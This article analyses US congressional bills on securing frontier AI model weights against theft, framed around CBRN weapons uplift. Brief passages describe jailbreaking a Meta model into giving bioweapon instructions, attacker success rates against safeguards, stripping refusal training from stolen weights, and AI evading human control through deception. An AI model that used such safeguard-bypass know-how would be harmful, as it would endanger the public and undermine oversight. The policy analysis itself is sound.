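# Congressional proposals tying weapons-of-mass-destruction capability to AI model security requirements

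## Why would Congress link an AI model's security to its help with weapons of mass destruction?

Since 2024, members of the United States Congress have proposed federal rules to protect the most capable AI models from theft or misuse, arguing that such models might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, whether chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released an early proposal in April 2024, and several bills followed. The senators' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, called for federal oversight of the largest models and described the plan as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks.

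No stand-alone bill of this kind has become law. In December 2025, Congress enacted a reduced version of one as section 6601 of the annual defense bill. The section directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on preventing AI theft, but it omits the original bill's reference to weapons capability and imposes no duties on companies.

### What a thief would take

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

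*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, is the standard study of how to protect model weights. It covers frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time (each bill in Congress sets its own legal definition). The study gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the cost, because running a trained model costs an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words.

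Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's controls. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send requests to those servers and get answers back, so the developer can filter both, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and close them. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. The developer then has no log of how the model is used and no account to close. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but the thief can remove them with further training. Nobody has a dependable remedy for this yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still includes, among its research priorities, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from openly released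 models so thoroughly that users cannot easily train it back in. Models with published weights give some idea of what could happen after a theft. An international panel of experts found in February 2026 that misuse of such models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

RAND's researchers think that, besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. They consider the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. The developer also cannot take back a stolen file. By early 2024 the researchers knew of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, and they cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

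### The theft argument

Analysts use the word "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm, compared with what that person could do without it. With that term in hand, the case for a federal security rule runs in four steps:

1. A frontier model gives uplift to someone trying to make a CBRN weapon.
2. The developer's safeguards hold that uplift back.
3. Theft of the weights removes the safeguards.
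4. The state therefore has an interest in preventing the theft.

Few people dispute that someone who steals an AI model can get around its safeguards, but almost every other part of the argument has doubters, some of whom spoke up at the outset.

On 19 September 2023 a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats heard three witnesses on the subject. Senator Maggie Hassan chaired it, and Romney was its senior Republican. In the hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (U.S. Senate, 2023), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that the American bioweapons programme of the Second World War employed roughly 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s, he added, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the steps with a handful of trained staff, though its attempts failed. Allen worried that cost and complexity, which had kept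 such weapons out of most people's reach, were both falling.

Jeff Alstott of RAND, who later co-authored its study on model weights, went further, testifying that existing AI could already help non-state actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He thought biology was worse than nuclear physics in one respect, because someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb must still obtain fissile material, whereas "all of our cells are the factories for a pandemic". If he is right, knowledge is the last barrier to such an attack, and a language model can supply it.

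Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed. He told the senators that the information barrier was already extremely low, so a chatbot that lowered it further would change little, and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority. Neither man had the data to settle the matter. Alstott mentioned a RAND experiment that compared teams with AI to teams without it, but it was unfinished and he would not discuss interim results. Researchers have run more such tests since, but a legislator who bases a rule on uplift is still relying on a quantity that scientists are learning to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats uplift studies, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, as work that still needs doing.

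If people can get dangerous help from a model without stealing it, theft makes less difference than the argument for security requirements supposes. At the U.S. Senate hearing, Hassan said a researcher had told senators the week before that his team got Meta's AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon, at a cost of $800 and a few hours' work. Defences have improved since then, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update that November, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Theft still makes some difference, because a developer can see repeated attempts on its own service and fix the weaknesses they expose, but can do neither once someone is running a stolen copy.

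A harder objection is that theft is only one way for a capability to spread. Some developers publish their models' weights, and RAND's researchers concede that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that models with published weights trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025. Specialised AI tools for biology are another route. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by a British institute, notes that researchers have already used one to generate a significantly modified virus. It adds that safeguards on frontier models do not affect tools that are already openly available.

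A model's abilities can also be copied without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In a joint advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, drawing billions of tokens (fragments of text) out of American models over millions of exchanges. The agencies describe DeepSeek and Moonshot AI copying skills such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. This is good evidence that distillation can copy general ability, but much weaker evidence that it can copy the ability to help with weapons.

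The know-how behind a model can leak as well as its weights, which is a reason for a security rule to cover both. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learns the methods can build an equivalent model more cheaply. These secrets are also harder to guard than a file because they are in documents, conversations and people's heads.

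Together, these routes suggest that guarding weights mostly delays access to dangerous capabilities. That delay may be very useful if defenders take advantage of it, but it is less protection than the four steps seem to imply.

The government's interest in model security rests on reasoning familiar from other hazardous industries. A developer has always had a commercial motive to protect its model weights, because losing them means losing an investment. But most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people, so a company that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend less on security than the public would want. In testimony to the U.S. Senate, Alstott said that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear authority over a model "predictably going to get millions of people killed". He suggested several places to put that authority, including a new agency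 and the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. People disagree less about whether the government has an interest than about what it should do, since it could also publish advice and leave the rest to the companies.

Romney told the witnesses that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. He also thought it unrealistic to expect senators to understand the safeguards well enough to draft a bill. Fifteen months later he introduced one, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616. Its findings cite the hearing to support the claims that advanced models could help create extreme national security risks and that the government may lack the authority to respond, but the bill does not mention Murdick's doubt.

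### Trigger and duty

Any law of this kind has a trigger, which is the legal test that decides which models or developers the law covers, and a security duty, which requires those developers to protect weights and related secrets from theft. Drafters can settle one without settling the other, and much confusion about these bills comes from treating them as one.

A bill can discuss weapons at length without using them to decide which developers must protect their model weights. The weapons may appear in the findings, which explain a bill's purpose but impose no obligations. They may also appear in the mission of a new office or in a list of dangers for which developers must test. Alstott, for example, wanted developers of powerful models to maintain security during and after training, largely because of bioweapons, but he suggested a threshold based on size, covering models several times larger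 than any then in existence. S. 5616 likewise pairs a broad description of the type of model with a measure of computing power.

A rule based on computing power is practical because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before the run begins. The company can find out what the model can do for a weapon-maker only by testing it after it exists, when a thief could already take it. However, such a rule will cover large models that are useless to a weapon-maker and miss small ones that are useful.

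### Executive Order 14110

Much of the legal wording came from the White House. On 30 October 2023, six weeks after the hearing, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), and is usable in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to show, or be easily modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

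The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to plan, make, obtain or use a CBRN weapon. This example describes a fairly narrow form of uplift, since it excludes help to a trained weapons scientist. The other two examples were powerful offensive cyber operations and the evasion of human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capability. The definition therefore depended on what the model could do without those safeguards, which matters for theft because a thief would get that same capability.

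The order told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to require companies to report on dual-use models that met this definition. Companies had to disclose who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report the results of adversarial testing, including tests on biological weapons. The order set no security standard, so a company with weak protections could comply by reporting them accurately.

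At first, the weapons definition had little effect on which models the reporting rule covered. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Romney and his co-sponsors used the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> in S. 5616.

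President Donald Trump revoked the order by Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House (2025) formally notified the Speaker of the House that March. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 brought back a category of covered frontier models, but the oversight it set up is voluntary and stops short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who wants a lasting rule has good reason to seek a statute from Congress, because undoing it would take another act of Congress, while a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone.

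### How a bill passes or dies

Congress is usually slow to pass laws. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on. Most bills get no further. For the rest to become law, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill unfinished by then must be reintroduced in the next one. Romney's group introduced the U.S. Senate bill on 19 December 2024, and it went to the Commerce Committee that day. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Romney retired. Backers can avoid this problem by attaching a proposal to legislation that Congress feels bound to pass, such as the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill. Section 6601 became law that way.

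## What would the Romney group's Senate bill have required?

S. 5616, which Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan introduced in December 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to protect the weights, test the models for weapons risks, and give the government a chance to block a release. The security requirement depended on a model's size and purpose, and evidence that a model could help make weapons mattered only to the decision about release. All of the sponsors except Hassan had sent an outline in a letter on 16 April 2024 to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and the three senators who worked with him on AI (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

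### The April 2024 framework

The senators' letter addressed the objection that Murdick had raised at the hearing the previous September. They granted that a determined person, especially one with expertise, could already find much of the dangerous information online. But they worried that a single tool would gather it all and give it to non-experts who typed in simple questions. They cited the writer Matt Korda, who had managed to get a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb. Korda reported that its first answers contained widely available information, but that further questions produced more precise estimates.

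The attached framework listed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons as dangers. The bill later added radiological weapons, such as Korda's dirty bomb. The framework covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators said that these would all be future models.

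The bill would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI to vet their customers, particularly foreign ones, and report large purchases to a federal overseer. Developers would have had to notify the overseer before starting to train a frontier model. During development, they would have had to add safeguards against the four dangers and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft of the model. They would also have needed a licence before release. A low-risk model might have been licensed for open release, meaning that anyone could download the weights, while a riskier one might have been licensed only for vetted customers or limited public access.

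The senators left open who the overseer should be. One option was a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Another was the Department of Commerce, which already had a standards institute and an export control bureau. A third was the Department of Energy, which had the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. The fourth was a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models did not fit neatly into any existing agency's work.

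KSL's news report *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* noted that the letter had few specifics. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the framework named no consequences for a developer or computing provider that broke the rules. It also observed that such plans assume the government has enough technical talent to carry them out.

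Senator Jack Reed's office had invited comments until 17 May. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, replied that day. It welcomed the framework but wanted the government to require tests during training and internal use as well as before release. It also asked for outside audits of developers' security and for an overseer that could change the computing threshold quickly. S. 5616 partly met each of these requests.

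### Which models the bill covered

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" is a type of model that meets all of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations;
- it is broadly capable and general-purpose, or its developer designed it to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
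- users in the United States have access to it.

S. 5616 would have covered a very large model for breeding crops, because its outputs relate to biology. The bill did not include the executive order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a specialised biology model had to be a thousand times larger to fall under the bill than under the order's reporting rule.

The threshold would also have become outdated quickly because, as MIRI warned the senators, better training methods would make it too high. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability kept halving every eight months, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. The bill's process for updating the definition was slow. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes at least every two years,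 based on what models could do to pose CBRN or cyber risks. A recommendation could have added weapons capability to the trigger, but only if Congress passed another law to adopt it.

Still, a numerical threshold has practical advantages that legislators evidently value. LawAI, a legal research institute, defended thresholds as useful and necessary, though imperfect, in comments on a California policy report. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure has also outlasted the bill and appears in recent state laws and a 2026 federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

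The bill defines a developer broadly, including anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, which means training an existing model further, usually to suit it to a particular job. A small firm can do this to a very large model at modest cost. If a company had published the weights of a covered model, a small firm that fine-tuned it would, on a plain reading, have become a covered developer with the same duties as the company that trained the original.

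The bill kept the framework's plans for hardware in a modified form. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check and record the identity of foreign customers. Owners of data centres able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would have had to report their identities and the centres' locations. A centre of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in under twelve days, though real training runs are less efficient. The bill dropped the duty to notify the government before a training run, so officials would have known where someone could train a covered model, but not necessarily when anyone was doing it.

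### Testing and review before release

The sponsors combined two of the framework's options for the overseer. Their bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Eight other agencies, including the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. To partly address the concern about technical talent, the office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on recruitment and pay.

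Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would issue standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and for reducing CBRN and cyber risks during training. The Under Secretary would also design an evaluation for developers to run before release and send in the results. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, called this a "take-home test".

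The evaluation would measure uplift, meaning how far a model increased CBRN and cyber risks above a "baseline risk". The bill defines the baseline as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model.

The person in the baseline case lacks only covered models, and still has textbooks, search engines and any AI model too small for the law to cover. As small models improved, the baseline would rise, and a new large model would look less dangerous by comparison. Covered models already on the market would not raise the baseline, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. The bill does not specify whether the "person" is a novice or a trained biologist, although the result could depend heavily on the choice. The measurement would be difficult even if the bill specified this.

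After receiving a developer's results, the Under Secretary could choose to review whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. The review would have to finish within 90 days of the Under Secretary accepting the developer's notice, and the developer would learn the result within five more days. If the Under Secretary found "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, the office could prohibit deployment.

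The Under Secretary would have to explain any prohibition. The developer could then submit new material and get a second review within 90 days, or ask the Secretary of Commerce to overturn the decision, which could take another 90 days. A company that tried both in turn might wait about nine months from its first notice. The bill does not provide for an appeal to a court, so a company seeking one would have to rely on general administrative law.

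The bill dropped the licence requirement and the tiers from the framework's licensing plan. It defines "deploy" as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to a model, whether by selling a service or by publishing the weights. A prohibition would apply to both, and the bill gives no explicit power to allow a paid service while forbidding open release. That is a loss because a developer can shut down a paid service but cannot recall published weights.

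Hassan's office also promised that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". The bill's text contains no such clause, but it lets a developer release a tested model unless the Under Secretary forbids it, which has much the same effect.

The bill may have been more permissive than its sponsors intended, because no clause requires a developer to wait for the review to finish. A company could have run the test, sent its notice and published the weights the next day, and a prohibition three months later would have come too late. The Secretary of Commerce could perhaps have required developers to wait, since the bill allows regulations on timelines, but it does not require any.

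### The security duty

Section 7 would require the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to "develop or identify" standards for covered developers to use in safeguarding model weights "and other sensitive information". CISA would work with the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the new Commerce office, and could draw on the joint security bulletins that agencies already publish. Under Section 8, every covered developer "shall implement" the standards and report its implementation to the Under Secretary.

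Unlike section 6601, this is a true security duty, but the senators left nearly all of its content to CISA. They did not specify whether the standards should stop a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service, which would require very different levels of security. Since CISA could "identify" standards as well as develop them, it could have met its obligation by choosing existing standards for ordinary corporate networks. "Other sensitive information" might have covered training methods, but the bill does not define the phrase.

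Section 7 also sets no deadline for CISA, although the bill gives the Under Secretary one year to write the red-teaming standards, the customer checks and the evaluation. The Secretary's power to set timelines covers the developers' duties in section 8 but not CISA's task in section 7. Until CISA acted, developers would have had no CISA standards to implement.

There is a decent argument for leaving the details to an agency. Narayanan and colleagues list preventing model theft among the techniques that still need tools nobody has fully developed for AI, and a standard fixed in a statute could soon be out of date. But that argument does not explain the missing deadline or why the senators gave CISA no goal, which they could have described in a sentence without choosing technical measures.

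Enforcement would have rested largely on the developers' own reports. The Under Secretary's reporting procedures "may" include ways to verify that a company had put the standards in place. MIRI had wanted more, arguing that "AI labs should not be responsible for grading their own homework". Developers would have had to report on their security measures, but the bill has no requirement to tell the government about a breach or theft.

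The bill ties security requirements to weapons capability more loosely than its publicity suggested. A company that trained a chatbot with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to meet the full security requirements once the chatbot was on sale in the United States, even if the evaluation showed that it added nothing to a would-be weapon-maker's abilities. If another company trained a virology model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would have no duties under section 8 and would not have to run the evaluation, even if outside scientists found that the model helped novices a great deal.

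All covered models would have faced the same security rule, regardless of how much uplift they showed in the evaluation, unless CISA chose to write stricter standards for the dangerous ones. Nothing in section 7 prevents CISA from doing so. But the test results would have arrived only when a developer was preparing for release, and a thief could have taken the weights months earlier.

A model could also have passed the government's review because its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief could undo that training, as MIRI reminded the senators. The model might therefore be safe enough to release as a service with safeguards and still be very dangerous if stolen. The government would have collected evidence about the model's abilities, but no clause in the bill used that evidence to decide how well the developer had to protect the model from theft.

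### Do the words "accessible to users" leave out unreleased models?

The bill's condition that users in the United States have access to a model was not in the April framework. The senators may have added it to reach foreign developers whose products Americans use. But if the law covers a model only once the public can use it, the developer has no duty to protect the weights during the months of testing before release, even though a new model is worth stealing as soon as training ends, and often before.

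The problem is even clearer if the Under Secretary finds that a model would help terrorists make a biological weapon and forbids its release. No outside user may then have access to the model, so the definition, read literally, no longer covers it, and its developer has no duty under this bill to keep the weights safe.

A court might well reject that reading. Much of the bill makes sense only if coverage begins before release:

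- The definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run".
- The red-teaming standards apply during development and training.
- The evaluation is for people "seeking to deploy a covered frontier artificial intelligence model", who by definition have not yet deployed it.

Judges usually try to avoid interpretations that make other parts of a statute pointless. The definition also refers to a "type" of model, which could mean the kind of model that people in the United States use. The bill also doesn't define "users", so the term might include a developer's own staff.

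These arguments are good for a model on its way to market but weaker for one that a company means to keep for itself, perhaps to help its researchers build the next model. Such a company is not seeking to deploy anything, and it could argue that the public has no access to any model of that type. It also would not have to run an evaluation, because the bill requires one only from developers seeking to deploy. Even on a generous reading, the bill therefore leaves real doubt about purely internal models.

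MIRI had warned about internal use in its reply to the framework, and the concern has grown since. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that had supported S. 5616, asks in its blueprint for federal visibility into frontier models that developers use internally. The senators could easily have avoided the problem with wording like that of *The FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and "storage" is the important word for theft.

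Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in which frontier AI statutes would apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. A security duty written that way could cover everything a large developer holds, regardless of whether a given model had users. It would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, but in most cases S. 5616 wouldn't either.

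### Penalties and money

The bill would have imposed up to 10 years in prison on anyone who knowingly deployed a covered model after the Under Secretary had prohibited its deployment. That penalty applied to no other violation, so even an executive who deliberately ignored the security standards would not have risked prison under the bill.

For security failures, the bill relied on civil fines of up to $1 million a day, which covered any breach of the act or its regulations. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to order compliance. The maximum fine would come to $365 million over a year, more than the reported training cost of GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, but the bill set no minimum, so the Under Secretary could have imposed a trivial sum. A company that met all of CISA's standards and still had its model weights stolen would have owed nothing under the bill, which made the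 quality of those standards more important.

The bill authorised $50 million for the new Commerce office, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate appropriation. The authorisation covered only that office, so CISA, which was to write the security standards, would have had to pay for the staff from its existing budget or ask for more money.

### Arguments over licensing, open models and cost

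The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) made the most enthusiastic case for the bill. Jason Green-Lowe, the centre's director, said that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", but he did not estimate either the security or the cost. He liked its combination of a fixed review period and heavy penalties, and hoped that the next Congress would take up the plan because the sitting one had no time left.

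The bill would have barred the Under Secretary from requiring use of the evaluation for anything other than CBRN and cyber risks, though the office would have studied unforeseen dangers and reported on them to Congress. The bill does not include MIRI's main request, which was for tests of whether a model might act dangerously on its own. *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes too far in describing the bill as a safeguard against misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It is also one of the few sources to mention the provisions against foreign cyberattacks.

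Romney called the bill a starting point for discussion, and Moran said the group had revised its ideas after hearing from the technology industry and others. The change from licences to a review that the Under Secretary could choose to open looks like a concession to critics, although the senators did not describe it as one.

The published objections mostly concern government approval in general or similar later bills. Reason (2025) reported that Dean Ball, one of the two advocates of regulating large developers, called a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The phrase would fit S. 5616 fairly well, because an Under Secretary who disliked a company, or was simply cautious, could have stopped a product based on a test that officials had designed and could interpret as they pleased.

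*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that the government has little hope of certifying a model as safe because developers cannot reliably predict or eliminate their own models' errors. It adds that a certificate might create false confidence. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the Food and Drug Administration's approach of approving medicines based on required trials would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically.

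Some of this criticism does not apply to S. 5616. Officials would have judged only whether safeguards against a short list of weapons risks were good enough, not whether a model was safe in general, and a developer could have gone ahead if officials did not act. The objection about discretion is harder to answer. The bill required explanations, deadlines and a second review, but the final appeal went to the Secretary of Commerce, the Under Secretary's superior.

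The best reply is probably that someone will decide anyway, and without a law it will be the company that profits from the release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for similar mandatory vetting and suggests using either the government's existing AI testing centre or licensed private auditors to stop unsafe models before they reach the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also describes a remarkable shift in opinion among Trump administration officials after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with its unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026.

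S. 5616 would have left most open-source work alone, because individual developers don't train models with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But its clause on fine-tuning could have covered a student who adapted a very large open model and then posted the result. In theory, the student would have had to give the government an evaluation and a report on cybersecurity, or face daily fines. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes an open-source developer's warning that people working "from dorm rooms and dining tables" could not cope with licensing before release. That warning applies to S. 5616 mainly in cases like this one.

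The security duty fits open models particularly badly. Once the government had allowed a company to publish its weights, CISA's standards would have no secret left to protect. The bill has no exemption for published weights, so a sensible regulator would have had to create one. The duty does make sense before publication, since a thief who takes an unreleased model gets it before the review. The senators could have fixed both this problem and the one with the fine-tuning clause in a few lines, by exempting lawfully public weights from the security duty and limiting the clause to companies that used a great deal of their own computing power.

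AEI argues that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the expense of approval far more easily than a startup, so the rules protect the leaders from competition. The senators had anticipated this objection and included a statement in their bill that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", though it had no legal force. The computing threshold gave new companies more practical protection, because a firm that can pay for a training run above the threshold can usually pay for some tests. A 90-day delay might hurt a developer more than the tests, particularly if a rival released a similar model in the meantime, but the bill did not require developers to wait.

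Protecting weights against a capable thief could cost much more than running an evaluation, and nobody could have estimated that cost before CISA wrote the standards. But the complaints about vetoes and licences hardly apply to this duty, because a company can guard its weights without needing permission to sell a product. A senator who thought the review office was a mistake could have removed the evaluation, the review and the prison terms, and kept section 7 and the part of section 8 that made section 7's standards binding.

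## What did the bill for an NSA security playbook propose, and what part became law?

Less than six months after the Romney group introduced S. 5616, four members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), or H.R. 3919. It would have directed the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for protecting certain AI from theft. The bill defined the AI it covered by its dangerous abilities, including expertise in CBRN matters, but imposed no duty on any developer. S. 5616 would have imposed a security duty on developers, but did not use weapons capability to decide which of them had to comply.

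Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, introduced the bill on 11 June 2025. His co-sponsors were the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi. LaHood and Gottheimer were the senior Republican and Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi held the same positions on the House committee on China.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. In September 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to counter weaknesses in AI, work with companies and researchers, and promote good security practices, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. Congress gave the center a basis in law in the fiscal 2025 defense act, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.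 LaHood's bill would have made the center responsible for the playbook. The NSA is a sensible choice because it breaks into foreign networks and knows how other states do it, but it does not regulate AI developers.

### What the playbook would have contained

The bill listed five things for the playbook to cover:

1. weak points in advanced AI data centres and at developers able to build the covered AI, especially weak points that ordinary computer systems do not share;
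2. the components and information that would help a thief develop such AI, including models and "core insights" into how developers train, run and engineer them;
3. strategies for detecting, preventing and responding to cyber threats;
4. the levels of security, if any, that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI;
5. how the government would be involved, including a hypothetical project to build covered AI in a highly secure government environment.

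The second item covers a developer's know-how as well as its model weights. The bill also defined theft broadly, to include cyberattacks, insiders and side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from physical signs such as a chip's power use. It covered the "exploitation of public interfaces" too, which presumably means distillation among other things.

The bill would have required the NSA to consult prominent AI developers and researchers when writing the playbook. The agency would have had to review companies' security and risk documents, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit companies' AI development sites. It would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect AI models from nation-states. The bill does not name one, but RAND runs several such centres and had published its study of model weights the year before.

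The bill would not have given the NSA any power over the companies, which could have refused a request to visit a laboratory or read an internal document. The sponsors tried to make cooperation easier by exempting the discussions from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records. Developers are more likely to describe their weaknesses in private, but the exemption would also have made it harder for outsiders to learn which companies had shaped the advice.

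The bill would have required the NSA to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days of enactment and a final report within 270 days. The final report would have had to include a version for the private sector and another for the public, and it could have included a classified annex.

A separate clause stated that the fourth item did not "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". The sponsors applied this clause only to the fourth item, probably because its mention of government "oversight" of AI systems was the only language in the bill that a future official could easily have cited as a grant of power.

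### How the bill used weapons capability

H.R. 3919 defined "covered AI technologies" as advanced AI with critical capabilities that the NSA director judges would pose a "grave national security threat if acquired or stolen by threat actors". Its examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in CBRN matters, cyber offense, model autonomy (acting without human direction), persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement.

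This definition, which two later bills copied, linked weapons capability to theft more directly than anything else in the 2025 bills. S. 5616 had based coverage on how much computing power went into a model and whether Americans could use it. H.R. 3919 based it on what would happen if someone stole the model, so a small virology model could qualify, while a huge model with no dangerous skills would not. The definition also covered models that the government had built and models that nobody outside the developer had ever used. S. 5616 had left it unclear whether unreleased models were covered.

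The bill required the director to decide which AI was dangerous enough to cover, but gave no method for deciding and no right to test a model or see a developer's test results. The comparison with human experts is also strange for weapons, because a model could be much worse than a trained virologist and still greatly help a beginner. Biden's executive order had referred to help for non-experts. The director could still have covered such a model, because the bill's list was only a set of examples, but the wording suggested a higher standard.

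CBRN expertise was one of six example abilities in the definition, and a model needed only one to qualify. Anthropic's Mythos could have qualified through its exceptional hacking skills, even without any knowledge of biology. If several leading models now match experts at cyber offense or research, the definition would cover most frontier models, whether or not they have CBRN expertise.

The bill's definition of "threat actors" is harder to reconcile with its concern about CBRN. It covered nation-states and "other highly resourced actors" capable of stealing the technology. A state with a weapons programme already employs chemists, biologists and nuclear engineers, so it has less to gain from a model's advice than a terrorist group without such experts. But the terrorist group is much less likely to break into a leading AI company.

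The best answer is that stolen model weights can spread. A state might pass them to a group it supports or lose them to another thief, and a criminal gang might sell them to anyone. Stopping skilled thieves would therefore also protect the public from unskilled users. The argument is reasonable, although the bill doesn't make it. It depends on how likely a state is to share something so valuable, and a state that has stolen an American model would usually have good reasons to keep it to itself.

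H.R. 3919 imposed no duty on companies, whether or not their models met its definition, so mistakes in the definition would have done them little harm. The definition determined what the NSA would study and write about. It might still have mattered later. If the NSA's director had formally decided that expert-level CBRN ability made a model's theft a grave threat, a future Congress could have based a binding rule on that decision.

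### A government site for building AI

The most ambitious part of H.R. 3919 was a study in which the NSA would have described how the United States might build the most dangerous AI systems in a highly secure government environment. The study had to cover cybersecurity, protection of model weights, access controls, counterintelligence, emergency plans, and defenses against insider threats, including staff vetting and security clearances.

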